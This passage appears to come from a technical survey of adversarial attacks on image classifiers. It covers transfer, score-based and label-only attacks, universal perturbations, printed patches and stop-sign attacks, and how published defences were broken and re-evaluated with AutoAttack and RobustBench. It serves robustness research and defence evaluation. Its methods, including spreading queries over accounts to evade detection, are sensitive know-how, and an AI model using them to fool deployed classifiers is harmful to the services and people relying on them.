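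With 800 queries, the same method fooled a model hosted by Amazon on 96.19% of examples and one hosted by Google on 88.94%. Both attacks used logistic regression, a much simpler type of model than a neural network, as the surrogate. According to Amazon's documentation, its model was also a logistic regression, which made it an easy target. *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016) gives the same two figures and reports that adversarial examples also transfer between models of different kinds, so an attacker doesn't need to know which kind the target is.

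The researchers had trained all three models themselves, on MNIST digits and through their own accounts, although these results are often cited as attacks on commercial classifiers. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (2018) points out that the Google service they attacked was designed for customers' own data, whereas Google had trained Cloud Vision on a large collection of its own. The perturbation budget was 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, large enough for the changes to be easily visible. In a harder test, the researchers used colour pictures of 43 kinds of traffic sign and a target they had trained locally, and 64% to 69% of the examples transferred with the same budget.

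Surrogates can also defeat defences that only hide the gradient. Papernot and colleagues adversarially trained an MNIST network with a budget of 0.15 and attacked it with a budget of 0.3. The fast gradient sign method succeeded on 10% of digits when it used the network's own gradients, but on 39% when it used those of a surrogate. An attacker with full access to the network should never do worse than one without it, so the network's own gradients must have been misleading. When they trained with a budget of 0.3, the attack using the surrogate's gradients succeeded on only 1.3%.

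### Estimating the gradient from scores

An attacker doesn't need a surrogate if the target returns a score for every label. The simplest approach changes one pixel value slightly in both directions and compares the results:

∂L/∂xᵢ ≈ [ L(x + h·eᵢ) − L(x − h·eᵢ) ] / 2h

Here eᵢ is a change to only the i-th value, and h is the size of the change. If the loss is 0.502 after the attacker raises a value by 1 and 0.498 after lowering it by 1, the estimated slope is 0.002. This finite-difference estimate takes two queries per value. One full gradient for a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels therefore takes 301,056 queries, and an iterative attack needs many gradients.

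*ZOO* (Chen, 2017) made such attacks practical by updating only some values at each step, prioritizing the important ones, and searching fewer dimensions. Other researchers measured how the loss changes along random directions that alter the whole picture, then combined the measurements into a rough gradient. These methods still needed hundreds of queries or more per picture. They can also fail when the loss is flat or noisy around the picture, because they depend on small differences in the score.

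Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), in *Square Attack*, dropped the gradient estimate. Their attack tries to lower a margin loss like Carlini and Wagner's. The program first adds vertical stripes one pixel wide, which use the full budget. It then picks a square at a random position and moves each of its colour channels to the upper or lower limit of the budget. It keeps the change only if the loss falls. The squares shrink as the search goes on.

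The square shape matters because most image classifiers at the time were convolutional networks, which apply small filters to square patches of the picture. For a given number of changed pixels, a square covers more of these patches completely than other shapes do. On ResNet-50, a widely used ImageNet classifier, the attack needed 73 queries on average, compared with 401 when the researchers scattered the same number of changed pixels over the picture and chose each sign independently.

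With a budget of 0.05, or about 13 on the scale from 0 to 255, the attack needed an average of 197 queries on Inception v3 and 31 on VGG-16, two other ImageNet classifiers. It failed on at most 0.3% of pictures. On VGG-16 the median was a single query, so the opening stripes alone were enough for at least half of the successful attacks. An earlier attack based on gradient estimates needed 957, 727 and 394 queries on Inception v3, ResNet-50 and VGG-16 respectively. All these figures are for attacks that accept any wrong label, which is the easier goal.

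Random search can even beat an attack with full access to the network. Mądry and colleagues had trained their MNIST network to resist L-infinity changes. Andriushchenko and colleagues tested it under an L2 budget of 2, where its gradients are known to be unreliable. The network's accuracy was 59.8% under projected gradient descent with 100 restarts and 16.7% under a single run of Square Attack.

### Attacks that use only the label

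If the target returns only a label, most small changes to a picture leave that label unchanged. The Boundary Attack, introduced by Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017) in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, therefore begins with a picture that the target already labels as the attacker wants, and gradually makes it more like the original. If any wrong label will do, the starting picture can be random noise. If the attacker wants a particular wrong label, the starting picture is a real picture of that class.

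At each step the program makes a random sideways move that keeps the picture at the same distance from the original. If the label is still wrong, it then moves the picture slightly closer to the original. It rejects any move that brings back the correct label. The picture therefore travels along the boundary between the two labels, where even a yes-or-no answer is informative. If far fewer than half of the sideways moves leave the label wrong, the program takes shorter moves. When about half do, the boundary is nearly flat at that scale and the length is suitable.

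On ResNet-50, the Boundary Attack took about 1.2 million queries per picture to converge, while the Carlini–Wagner attack took 16,000 predictions and as many gradient calculations. The final changes were about equally small, which is surprising given how little information the Boundary Attack uses. An attacker who only wants a convincing picture can stop much earlier. In one illustration, the program started from a photograph of a Dalmatian and moved it towards a photograph of a tiger cat. After about 10,000 queries, people would have seen only a cat, but the network still classified the picture as a Dalmatian.

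Brendel and colleagues also tried the attack on two commercial models from Clarifai, one that identifies brand names and one that identifies celebrities. Clarifai had trained these itself, so they were more realistic targets than the MNIST models in the surrogate experiments. The attack found adversarial versions of the pictures, but most needed larger changes than were needed against ImageNet networks, and some had slightly noticeable noise. The paper shows only five examples for each model and gives no success rate.

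Later attacks got more out of each label. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, estimate the direction of the gradient at the boundary from yes-or-no answers. The program first finds a boundary point x_b by binary search between the original and a misclassified picture. It then makes small moves from x_b in B random directions u₁ to u_B and calculates:

g ≈ (1/B) · Σ φ(x_b + δ·u_b) · u_b

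The function φ is +1 if the label is wrong after the move and −1 if it is right, and δ is the length of the move. Directions that lead to a wrong label count positively and the others negatively, so the average points roughly away from the correct label. The program takes a step that way, then returns to the boundary at a point closer to the original. *Back in Black* (2021), a comparison of such attacks, reports that HopSkipJump did better than the Boundary Attack against several defences on MNIST with the same number of queries.

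| Attack | Feedback | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Carlini–Wagner | Gradients | 16,000 predictions and 16,000 gradients per picture (ResNet-50) |
| Square Attack | Scores | 73 queries per picture on average (ResNet-50) |
| Boundary Attack | Labels | 1.2 million queries per picture (ResNet-50) |
| Surrogate | Labels | 800 to 6,400 queries in total for training (MNIST) |

The table makes scores look more useful than they are, because Square Attack stops at the first wrong label within a fixed budget, while the Carlini–Wagner attack and the Boundary Attack keep searching for the smallest possible change. Still, sending thousands of nearly identical pictures to a paid service is expensive, and the service's owner may notice. Papernot and colleagues suggest that attackers could avoid detection by spreading their queries over several accounts.

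### One perturbation for many pictures

The attacks so far calculate a new change for every picture. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, found that a single small change can make a classifier mislabel most pictures. They looked for a perturbation v that satisfies two conditions:

P( C(x + v) ≠ C(x) ) ≥ r and ‖v‖ ≤ ε

P is the probability over ordinary pictures x, C is the classifier, and r is the share of pictures whose label should change. The program starts with v at zero and goes through a set of training pictures. For each picture whose label v does not already change, it uses DeepFool to find the smallest extra change that moves the picture across the classifier's decision boundary, adds that change to v, and shrinks the result if it exceeds the size limit. It repeats this process until v changes the labels of the required share of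 pictures.

*A Tutorial on Adversarial Learning Attacks and Countermeasures* (2022) reports that the best of these perturbations changed the label of up to 93% of pictures. *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) reports that 2,000 training pictures, only two for each ImageNet class, were enough to produce a perturbation that changed about 50% of labels. It also notes that a distortion of 4% is often slightly visible, which is why Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues called their perturbations "quasi-imperceptible".

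A perturbation made for VGG-16 also changed the labels of at least 56% of pictures on each of five other networks, so it worked on pictures and networks that were not used to find it. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues attribute this to the geometry of the classifiers. The shortest paths from different pictures to a decision boundary run in correlated directions, so a single vector can move many pictures across. An attacker can calculate such a perturbation in advance and use it without queries or further computation.

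### Networks that output perturbations

A universal perturbation cannot adapt to the picture. In *Adversarial Transformation Networks* (2017), Baluja and Fischer trained a second neural network to do so. This network, g, takes a picture and returns an adversarial version of it in one pass. Its training minimises a sum of two terms:

β·d₁(g(x), x) + d₂( f(g(x)), r(f(x), t) )

The first term keeps the new picture close to the original. The second compares the target model's output f(g(x)) with a desired output, in which the function r has moved the label t to the top and kept the other labels in the same order. The constant β balances the two terms. The attacker needs the target's gradients to train g, because the error must pass back through f to reach g's weights. After training, the attacker can generate adversarial examples with g alone.

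Poursaeed, Katsman and colleagues (2018) extended the approach in *Generative Adversarial Perturbations*. Their network can produce a separate perturbation for each picture, or turn a fixed pattern of noise into one universal perturbation. They scaled its output to stay within the allowed perturbation size, so they could use the training loss just for fooling the target. They attacked both ordinary classifiers and models that label every pixel of a street scene.

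Whether training a network to generate perturbations saves computation depends mostly on how many pictures will be attacked. Ten training passes over 50,000 pictures, with one gradient calculation per picture in each pass, take 500,000 gradient calculations. Projected gradient descent with 50 steps takes 50 per picture, so the trained network requires less total computation after about 10,000 pictures. For a test of 100 pictures, searching for each perturbation separately requires far less.

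Each of Baluja and Fischer's networks targets only one label, so an attacker who wants another label has to train another network. A change to the target model may also make an existing network useless. A trained network gives only one answer per picture, so it cannot restart or run longer after a failure, as a per-picture search can. Its main advantage is speed, which helps when a developer needs many adversarial examples for training or an attacker has to alter pictures as they arrive.

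### Printed objects and patches

A perturbation that fools a classifier as a digital file may fail once the picture is printed and photographed, because this changes the colours, scale and angle. In *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (2016), Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio printed adversarial pictures, photographed them with a phone, and found that a classifier still mislabelled many of them. Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) replied in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection in Autonomous Vehicles* that a camera on a moving car views a sign from many distances and angles. In their tests, a network correctly classified most such pictures of altered signs.

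Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017) dealt with this problem in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*. Their method, expectation over transformation, looks for a change that works on average over a whole range of viewing conditions:

maximise the average over t in T of log P( y* | t(x′) ), while keeping t(x′) close to t(x) on average

T is a set of random transformations, such as rotations, changes of scale, shifts in brightness and camera noise. The attacker chooses T to cover the conditions in which the object is likely to be seen. At each step, the program draws several transformations, applies each to the current picture x′, calculates the gradient for the wrong label y* through each, and takes a step along the average gradient. A pattern that works from only one angle contributes little to this average, so the search favours patterns that keep working as the view changes.

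For a solid object, the attacker alters the surface colours of a three-dimensional model, and the transformations include rendering that model from different viewpoints. The team printed a turtle designed to make Inception v3 classify it as a rifle, then photographed it 100 times from various viewpoints. The classifier labelled 82 of the photographs as a rifle, gave 16 other incorrect labels, and labelled 2 correctly as a turtle.

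*Adversarial Patch* (Brown, Mané and colleagues, 2017) combines expectation over transformation with a universal perturbation. The attacker optimises a small printed sticker over many scenes, positions, sizes and angles. The budget limits the sticker's area but not how much the pixels inside it may change. The patch is therefore easy to see, but the attacker can put it next to an object without knowing anything else about the scene. In the best-known demonstration, a sticker beside a banana made a classifier answer "toaster".

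Road signs became the main test of whether such attacks matter outside the laboratory. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues made a classifier read a stop sign as a speed limit sign by putting stickers on it. Lu and colleagues objected in a second 2017 paper that the experimenters had cropped each picture to the sign and resized it before classification. Doing so removed most of the variation in distance and angle that a car's camera would record. A car needs a detector, which must first find the sign in the whole scene. Two standard detectors still recognised the altered signs.

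Eykholt and colleagues then attacked an object detector, YOLO v2, in *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* (2018). They had full access to the detector, and they filmed stop signs while approaching them, using either stickers or a poster that covered the whole sign. In the laboratory the detector missed the sign in more than 85% of video frames. Outdoors it missed the sign in 72.5% of frames with the poster and 63.5% with the stickers. The attack still worked outdoors, but the lower rates support the objection that laboratory tests overstate its effectiveness. These rates also don't measure the risk of an accident, since a car that combines several frames, a map and other sensors may need only one good view of the sign.

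### Useful features that people do not perceive

Transfer and universal perturbations both suggest that separately trained networks share weaknesses. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) trace these weaknesses to the training data. They argue that pictures contain patterns that predict the label well but that people don't notice and that a small change can reverse. For two classes with labels y = −1 and y = +1, they define a feature as a function f that assigns each picture x a number. A feature is useful if y·f(x) is positive on average. It is robustly useful if the average stays positive after an attacker makes the worst permitted change to each picture. A non-robust feature is useful but not robustly useful.

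Training a network only for accuracy does not favor robust features. If a faint texture helps to separate cats from dogs, the network will use it along with ears and noses. An attacker can then add the cat texture to a picture of a dog without a person noticing.

The main experiment tests whether adversarial changes contain such features. Ilyas and colleagues took pictures from CIFAR-10, chose a random target label for each, and altered the picture slightly until a normally trained network gave that label. They then labeled each altered picture with its target, so a picture of a dog might be labeled "cat". A new network trained only on these pictures still classified 63.3% of ordinary, unaltered test pictures correctly, compared with the 10% expected from guessing. The visible objects had no connection with the labels, so the network must have learned from the small changes.

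In a harder version, each picture's target label was the class after its true one, so a network that relied on visible objects would consistently mislabel ordinary test pictures. Accuracy was lower but still 43.7%. In a further experiment, the researchers used an adversarially trained network to make pictures that contained mainly robust features. Ordinary training on these pictures, without adversarial examples, produced a network with some resistance to attack.

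This account explains transfer well. If two networks learn the same non-robust features from similar data, a change that alters those features will fool both. It also suggests why adversarial training reduces accuracy, since the training stops the network from using some patterns that predict the label.

Critics mostly accept the experiment but dispute how broadly its conclusions apply. In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) constructed adversarial examples that fool one network but do not transfer to others, and a new network trained on them learns nothing useful about ordinary pictures. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) likewise distinguishes examples that use non-robust features from "adversarial bugs", which exploit blind spots in one set of weights. The original theory does not cover these bugs.

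Other replies concern what the features are. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) proposes that many of these features are small parts of things people recognise, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers, and so are entangled with robust features. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether they are useful in general. It reports that networks learn poorly from them when trained without labels, although features as useful as natural ones should also work in that setting. The 63.3% result still shows that adversarial changes are not always meaningless noise, but it doesn't establish that every adversarial example works through features of the data.

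### Comparing transfer attacks fairly

By 2026 researchers had published more than a hundred methods for improving transfer, often claiming theirs was the best. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, compared them under the same conditions. They used 1,000 pictures, an L-infinity budget of 16 on the scale from 0 to 255 and, for most methods, ResNet-50 as the surrogate. They tested the altered pictures on eight ordinary classifiers, including ResNet-50 itself, and on five defences. The table shows the percentage of pictures that received a wrong label in attacks where any wrong label counts as success. ViT is a vision transformer, a network with a very different design from ResNet-50's.

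| Method | ResNet-50 | ViT | Adversarially trained model | Average of all 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign method | 49.2 | 11.9 | 40.0 | 30.3 |
| Iterative version | 99.6 | 7.5 | 39.7 | 27.7 |
| Iterative, with momentum | 99.9 | 14.5 | 40.6 | 38.3 |
| Iterative, with variance tuning | 99.6 | 31.9 | 41.9 | 52.7 |
| Maximin expected flatness | 99.3 | 68.4 | 47.6 | 77.5 |
| Operator-perturbation method | 99.8 | 90.6 | 60.9 | 91.2 |

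The iterative attack almost always succeeds on the surrogate but transfers worse than the one-step attack. Excluding ResNet-50, its average success rate is 21.7%, compared with 28.7% for the one-step attack. The extra steps fit the perturbation to features of the surrogate that other models don't share. The more successful methods avoid this by averaging. Momentum combines the current gradient with earlier ones, and variance tuning uses gradients from nearby images. The flatness method searches for a region where the loss is high everywhere, because another model's loss is more likely to be high there too. The operator-perturbation method averages over many random transformations, much as expectation over transformation does for printed objects.

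Progress has been uneven despite the many publications. Two methods that came after variance tuning, AI-FGTM and AdaMSI-FGM, had average success rates of only 36.3% and 39.9%. Wang and colleagues blame unfair comparisons, in which researchers tested new methods only against weak older ones. Success rates for trained perturbation networks also varied widely, from 42.9% to 75.1%. The best of them fooled four convolutional networks on more than 98% of pictures but fooled ViT on only 53.5%.

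In the column for the adversarially trained model, even the weakest methods scored about 40%. This probably reflects the model's ordinary mistakes, because the benchmark counts every wrong label as a success. Most methods scored only slightly higher.

Attacks meant to produce one particular wrong label transfer far less well. Among the methods that transform the input, the best average success rate was 56.6%, achieved by a method designed for attacks where any wrong label counts as success. Against the adversarially trained model, that method succeeded on 0.2% of pictures. It is therefore still hard to make a secret model with good defences give a chosen answer by transfer alone.

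Wang and colleagues also recommend saving adversarial examples as ordinary image files before testing them, because rounding the pixel values can weaken an attack that works only with exact decimals. They want papers to report how much computation each attack uses, since many recent methods outperform older ones by calculating several gradients instead of one.

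## How broken defences changed testing, 2017 to 2021

Defensive distillation made gradients too small for the usual attacks to follow but left the adversarial examples in place. Many later defences failed in a similar way. Three studies between 2017 and 2020, all co-authored by Nicholas Carlini, re-tested 32 published defences and detectors. They broke 29 completely or largely and one partly. The other two, both forms of adversarial training, held up.

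### Ten detectors

By 2017 several groups had stopped trying to classify adversarial examples correctly and were trying to detect and reject them. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) tested ten detectors from seven papers and evaded all ten.

Carlini and Wagner first ran their own attack from the year before, without trying to avoid detection. Six of the ten detectors did much worse than their developers had claimed. The developers' most common mistake was testing with weak attacks. One detector, a small network that reads the classifier's inner layers, caught 99% of adversarial examples made with simple attacks such as the fast gradient sign method. Against the Carlini–Wagner attack, the best version the researchers could train caught 81%, and it also rejected 28% of ordinary pictures.

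Other detectors worked against the stronger attack but failed once it was adapted to evade them. One was a separate network that caught 98% of adversarial examples on MNIST. Carlini and Wagner combined it with the classifier into a single function with one extra label, "adversarial". The logit for this label is (D + 1) times the classifier's highest logit, where D is the detector's score, which is positive for pictures it classifies as adversarial. If the highest logit is 10, a D of 0.5 gives the extra label a logit of 15, so the function outputs "adversarial", while a D of −0.2 gives it 8, so the function outputs the classifier's label. An attacker who makes this function output an ordinary wrong label has therefore fooled both networks. The attack succeeded every time, and the average L2 change rose only from 2.05 to 2.31.

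The same construction failed at first against a detector that classifies a picture many times with random parts of the network switched off and rejects it if the answers vary. The detector still caught 60% of the examples. Its score was based on probabilities, so no single value of the constant c worked for the whole search, as had happened with cross-entropy in the researchers' earlier tests. They needed a different loss to break the detector. A developer who stopped after the first attempt would have reported that the detector worked fairly well.

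Some detectors also worked only because of peculiarities of MNIST. One looked for unusual values in the statistical components that vary least among ordinary pictures. On MNIST these components mostly describe the border of the image, which is almost always blank in real digits but not in adversarial examples. The difference disappeared on CIFAR-10, whose pictures have no blank border. Another detector assumed that adversarial examples look less typical of their assigned class than ordinary pictures do, but on CIFAR-10 the adversarial version looked more typical than the original 80% of the time.

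*Adversarial Example Defenses* (2017) describes attacks on combinations of weak defences and concludes that a combination is not much harder to beat than the individual defences.

### Flat and noisy gradients

Defences most often seemed to work because they had obfuscated gradients, a term Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) introduced in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*. A defence has obfuscated gradients if its design makes the gradient useless to an attacker. The gradient may be missing or wrong, change randomly between runs, or shrink to nothing or grow without limit during a very long computation.

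A flat gradient can make an attack fail even when an adversarial example still exists. Suppose a classifier takes one input value and answers "cat" if the value is below 0.45 and "dog" otherwise. The attacker has a cat with a value of 0.42 and can change it by up to 0.05. The loss rises with the value, so a gradient attack moves it to 0.47 and gets "dog". Now suppose the developer rounds the value to the nearest tenth before classifying it. The value 0.42 becomes 0.4, and so do 0.419 and 0.421, so the gradient is zero and the attack stays where it is. But 0.47 becomes 0.5, which the classifier still labels "dog".

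Athalye and colleagues get past such a step with a method called Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation. The program runs the whole defence, including the rounding, to calculate the output, but it calculates the gradient as if the rounding step returned its input unchanged. In the toy case, the gradient then points upwards again and the attack reaches 0.47. The gradient is slightly wrong, so the attack may need more steps. The output still has to come from the real defence. When the researchers used the approximation for both calculations, the attack was far less effective or failed.

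A defence that makes random choices each time it classifies a picture causes a different problem. Suppose the slope for one pixel value is +3 or −1 with equal probability. Raising the value raises the loss on average, but an attacker who takes equal steps based on one sample each goes up half the time and down half the time, and makes no overall progress. If the attacker averages 20 samples before each step, the direction is wrong less than 1% of the time. This averaging is expectation over transformation, the method used to make the printed turtle, applied to the defence's random choices instead of the camera's viewpoint.

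### Nine defences from one conference

Athalye and colleagues tested nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. All nine claimed white-box robustness without a mathematical proof. Seven had obfuscated gradients. The researchers broke six of these completely and one partly, within the threat model each paper had set. The typical mistake was to treat the failure of a gradient attack as evidence of robustness.

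One of the broken defences randomly resized and padded each picture. Inception v3 with this defence still classified 32.8% of pictures correctly under the developers' strongest attack. The developers had dismissed an attack over a larger range of random choices as "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues averaged the gradient over random samples and reduced the accuracy to 0%, even though they counted a picture as fooled only if it was misclassified all ten times. Another defence, stochastic activation pruning, randomly switches off parts of the network. Its developers had tested it with only a single gradient step.

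PixelDefend uses a second network to replace each picture with a similar but more typical one. Its developers claimed 46% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 and argued that an attacker couldn't usefully calculate a gradient through the replacement process. Athalye and colleagues approximated the gradient and reduced the accuracy to 9%. Defense-GAN, which works on a similar idea, was the one defence they broke only partly, with an attack that succeeded 45% of the time on MNIST.

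A broken defence can also weaken adversarial training. Thermometer encoding replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, which breaks the gradient. Its developers adapted an attack to this format, trained on the resulting examples, and reported 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Athalye and colleagues' attack reduced this to 30%, well below the 47% they list for Mądry's adversarial training alone. The attack used in training had been too weak to produce the examples the network needed to learn from.

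They also published a list of signs that a gradient attack is failing for the wrong reason:

- A one-step attack succeeds more often than an iterative one.
- A black-box attack does better than a white-box attack.
- An attack with an unlimited budget does not reach 100% success.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples where the gradient attack finds none.
- A larger budget does not raise the success rate.

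Each of these should be impossible if the white-box attack is working well. For example, an attacker with an unlimited budget can replace the picture with one of something else. The five checks don't catch every case, so passing them all doesn't prove that a model is robust.

### Thirteen defences with adaptive tests

Developers then began to attack their own defences in earnest. According to *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020), the share of defences with an adaptive test rose from close to zero in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues attacked thirteen recent defences from three leading conferences and got past every one, although almost all the defences had such a test. The developers of twelve agreed that the attacks worked, and those of the thirteenth did not reply to the first message.

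Tramèr and colleagues chose the thirteen defences to illustrate different ideas, so the result doesn't give a failure rate for defences in general. But they settled on the list before attacking any of them and dropped none afterwards, and all thirteen came from peer-reviewed papers.

The most common mistake this time was to reuse an adaptive attack that had broken an earlier defence without changing it to suit the new one. Many of the developers' attacks were also more complicated than necessary. The attacks that succeeded were nearly always simpler and used only known techniques.

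Some developers had picked a loss that didn't measure whether an attack succeeded. Suppose an attack must fool both a classifier and a detector, and each has a score that is positive when it is fooled. An attacker who maximises the sum of the scores will prefer a picture that scores 9 on the classifier and −1 on the detector to one that scores 1 on both, because the first total is 8 and the second is 2. But the detector catches the first picture, while the second fools both models. A better search makes the problem worse because it finds pictures like the first more reliably.

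One of the thirteen defences, k-winners-take-all, is designed to destroy the gradient. It keeps only the k largest outputs in each layer of the network and sets the others to zero. A tiny change in the picture can change which outputs are kept, so the loss jumps abruptly and its gradient at one point is a poor guide to its values nearby. Tramèr and colleagues sometimes used attacks that need only the model's scores or labels for losses like this, even when they had full access to the model.

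Tramèr and colleagues concluded in 2020 that nobody can automate adaptive attacks, because none of their attacks would have worked against all thirteen defences they tested. Nasr and colleagues retested language-model defences in a similar way in 2025.

### Attack libraries and their default settings

By then, developers testing a defence could get most standard attacks from free software libraries. CleverHans appeared in 2016, Foolbox in 2017 and IBM's Adversarial Robustness Toolbox in 2018. All three let a tester change one part of an attack without rewriting the rest.

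The tester puts each model in a wrapper, a short piece of code with a standard interface that accepts a picture and returns scores and, where possible, gradients. The loss, perturbation budget and search method are separate parts, so the tester can attack another network by writing a new wrapper and keeping everything else. Switching from an L-infinity to an L2 budget mainly changes how the program projects a picture back into the budget and scales its steps. Without access to gradients, the tester can replace projected gradient descent with the Boundary Attack, which came from the same research group as Foolbox. TextAttack later applied a similar design to text.

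These libraries gave researchers a common version of each attack, so a mistake in home-made attack code was less likely to be mistaken for robustness. They did not standardise the settings, though. A tester still has to choose the loss, number of steps, step size and number of restarts, and the library fills in a default for anything left out. If the defaults are 10 steps of 0.5 and the tester allows each pixel value to change by up to 8, the attack can change it by only 5, and the model looks more robust than it is. Results can also be wrong if the wrapper around the model omits one of the defence's preprocessing steps, because the program then attacks a different model from the one the developer wants to test.

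Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, measured how much an attack's settings matter, though not how often developers had accepted a library's defaults. They attribute failures of projected gradient descent to its fixed step size and the cross-entropy loss. Running the attack for longer does not solve the problem, because the loss usually levels off after a few steps. One CIFAR-10 network had 79.67% accuracy under attacks that used cross-entropy, but 41.16% when the same search used a better loss.

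### AutoAttack

Croce and Hein therefore built AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that needs no tuning. Two of them are versions of Auto-PGD, a form of projected gradient descent that adjusts its step size automatically. It explores first, with steps twice as large as the perturbation budget. At set points, it halves the step size if fewer than three quarters of recent steps raised the loss or if the best loss has stopped improving, then continues from the image with the highest loss so far.

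One version of Auto-PGD uses cross-entropy. The other uses a new loss, the difference of logits ratio:

L = −( z_y − max{zᵢ : i ≠ y} ) / ( z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎ )

Here z_y is the logit of the correct label, and z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the largest and third-largest logits. If the correct label has a logit of 5 and the next two have 2 and 1, the loss is −3/4. If a defence multiplies every logit by 100, the loss is −300/400, which is still −3/4. Therefore, a defence can no longer hide the gradient by enlarging the logits, as defensive distillation does. AutoAttack uses a variant of this loss that targets each of the nine most likely wrong labels in turn.

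The third attack, FAB, looks for the smallest change that crosses a decision boundary. The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients and is limited to 5,000 queries per picture. A picture counts as correctly classified only if all four attacks fail on it.

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 models from 35 papers. For 48 of the 49 deterministic models, it found a lower accuracy than the developers had reported, and for 13 of them the gap was more than ten percentage points. For the remaining model, whose developers had used 180 restarts, AutoAttack's figure was 0.03 points higher. It also found a lower accuracy than reported for all nine models with random components, by more than ten points for seven of them. The table shows the accuracy, in per cent, of four of the models under each attack.

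| Defence | Reported | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, new loss | FAB | Square Attack | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training (CIFAR-10) | 58.0 | 57.0 | 53.4 | 53.8 | 61.4 | 53.4 |
| Neural level sets (CIFAR-10) | 43.2 | 79.7 | 41.2 | 40.7 | 48.0 | 40.2 |
| k-winners-take-all (CIFAR-10) | 52.4 | 40.0 | 32.3 | 79.3 | 20.4 | 18.5 |
| Training on generated attacks (MNIST) | 94.6 | 94.1 | 93.6 | 94.7 | 88.0 | 88.0 |

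No single attack is the best against all four defences. FAB did not fool the k-winners-take-all network on any picture the network had classified correctly, while Square Attack reduced its accuracy to 20.4%. Using the four attacks together lowered it slightly further, because different attacks succeed on different pictures.

Croce and Hein describe AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences. It runs the same four attacks whatever the defence is, so it can't exploit a particular weakness the way an adaptive attacker would. A developer can also keep changing a defence until AutoAttack fails. An AutoAttack score is therefore an upper limit on a model's worst-case accuracy, and the true figure may be much lower.

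### RobustBench

RobustBench, a public leaderboard started in 2020, uses AutoAttack to rank image classifiers. Its developers consider adaptive tests valuable but too slow to standardise. They argue that AutoAttack is accurate enough if they restrict which models may enter, so they exclude, for example, classifiers whose gradient is zero. They also publish the networks so other researchers can attack them. If somebody finds a stronger attack, the leaderboard shows its result next to the AutoAttack score.

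On 2 April 2026, the top model on RobustBench for CIFAR-10 classified 93.68% of pictures correctly without an attack and 73.71% under attack with an L-infinity budget of 8 out of 255. Its developers used adversarial training on a very large network with 300 million extra synthetic pictures. With the same attack budget, Mądry's 2017 network scores 44.04% and an ordinary network 0%. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the best score under attack on 3 April 2026 was 42.66%. The newest models near the top of the CIFAR-10 ranking date from 2024, so better results may have been achieved since.

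The CIFAR-10 list also shows how a defence can raise a model's AutoAttack score without making it more robust. MeanSparse is an add-on that removes small variations inside a trained network. It raised the top model's AutoAttack score from 73.71% to 75.28%. When testers approximated the gradient through the add-on, as Athalye and colleagues had done for other defences, the score fell to 73.10%, slightly below the original model's. On another CIFAR-10 network, the score rose from 71.07% to 72.08% with the add-on and then fell to 68.94%. RobustBench lists a similar result on CIFAR-100, with scores of 42.67% without the add-on, 44.78% with it and 42.25% when the gradient was approximated.

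The gap is larger for k-winners-take-all, whose accuracy falls from 18.5% under AutoAttack to 7.4% under Square Attack with more restarts. Readers can still miss these corrections. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) calls the network with MeanSparse the most robust on CIFAR-10 and cites the 75.28% figure.

Bunzel mainly examines how much ordinary accuracy networks lose when they are made robust. Papers on defences rarely compare the accuracy of defended and undefended networks. Across 186 models from RobustBench, the defended networks were less accurate on unaltered pictures than ordinary networks of the same or a similar design. With L-infinity budgets, the average gap was 7.6 points on CIFAR-10, 17.5 on CIFAR-100 and 8.5 on ImageNet. About half of the comparisons use a similar design rather than the same one. With exact matches alone, the CIFAR-100 gap shrinks to 14.0 points, but the other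 two hardly change.

AutoAttack is also too strong for some purposes. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), a comparison of image classifiers, uses the fast gradient sign method and projected gradient descent instead, because AutoAttack reduces nearly every network without adversarial training to below 10% accuracy, which leaves their scores too close together to compare. The paper also cites earlier criticism that AutoAttack's changes are easy to detect and that its results depend on image resolution.

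### Proofs of robustness

An attack can prove that a model fails on a picture, but not that the model is safe from other attacks. A certified defence comes with a mathematical proof that no change within a stated budget can alter the model's answer. Where both kinds of evidence exist, the true worst-case accuracy must lie between the accuracy the proof guarantees and the accuracy measured under attack. For one MNIST network that Croce and Hein tested, the proof guarantees at least 93.32% and accuracy under AutoAttack was 93.96%, so a better attack could lower the measured figure by at most 0.64 percentage points. The figures for a certified CIFAR-10 network on RobustBench are just as close, at 32.24% and 32.64%, but that network classifies only 44.73% of unaltered pictures correctly.

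Methods that analyse a network layer by layer are hard to apply to large networks. Randomised smoothing avoids this problem because it only needs the network's answers. The developer takes a classifier f and builds a smoothed classifier g:

g(x) = the label c that maximises P( f(x + η) = c )

Here η is random noise from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, added separately to every pixel value. In practice, the program makes many noisy copies of the picture, classifies each one and returns the most common label.

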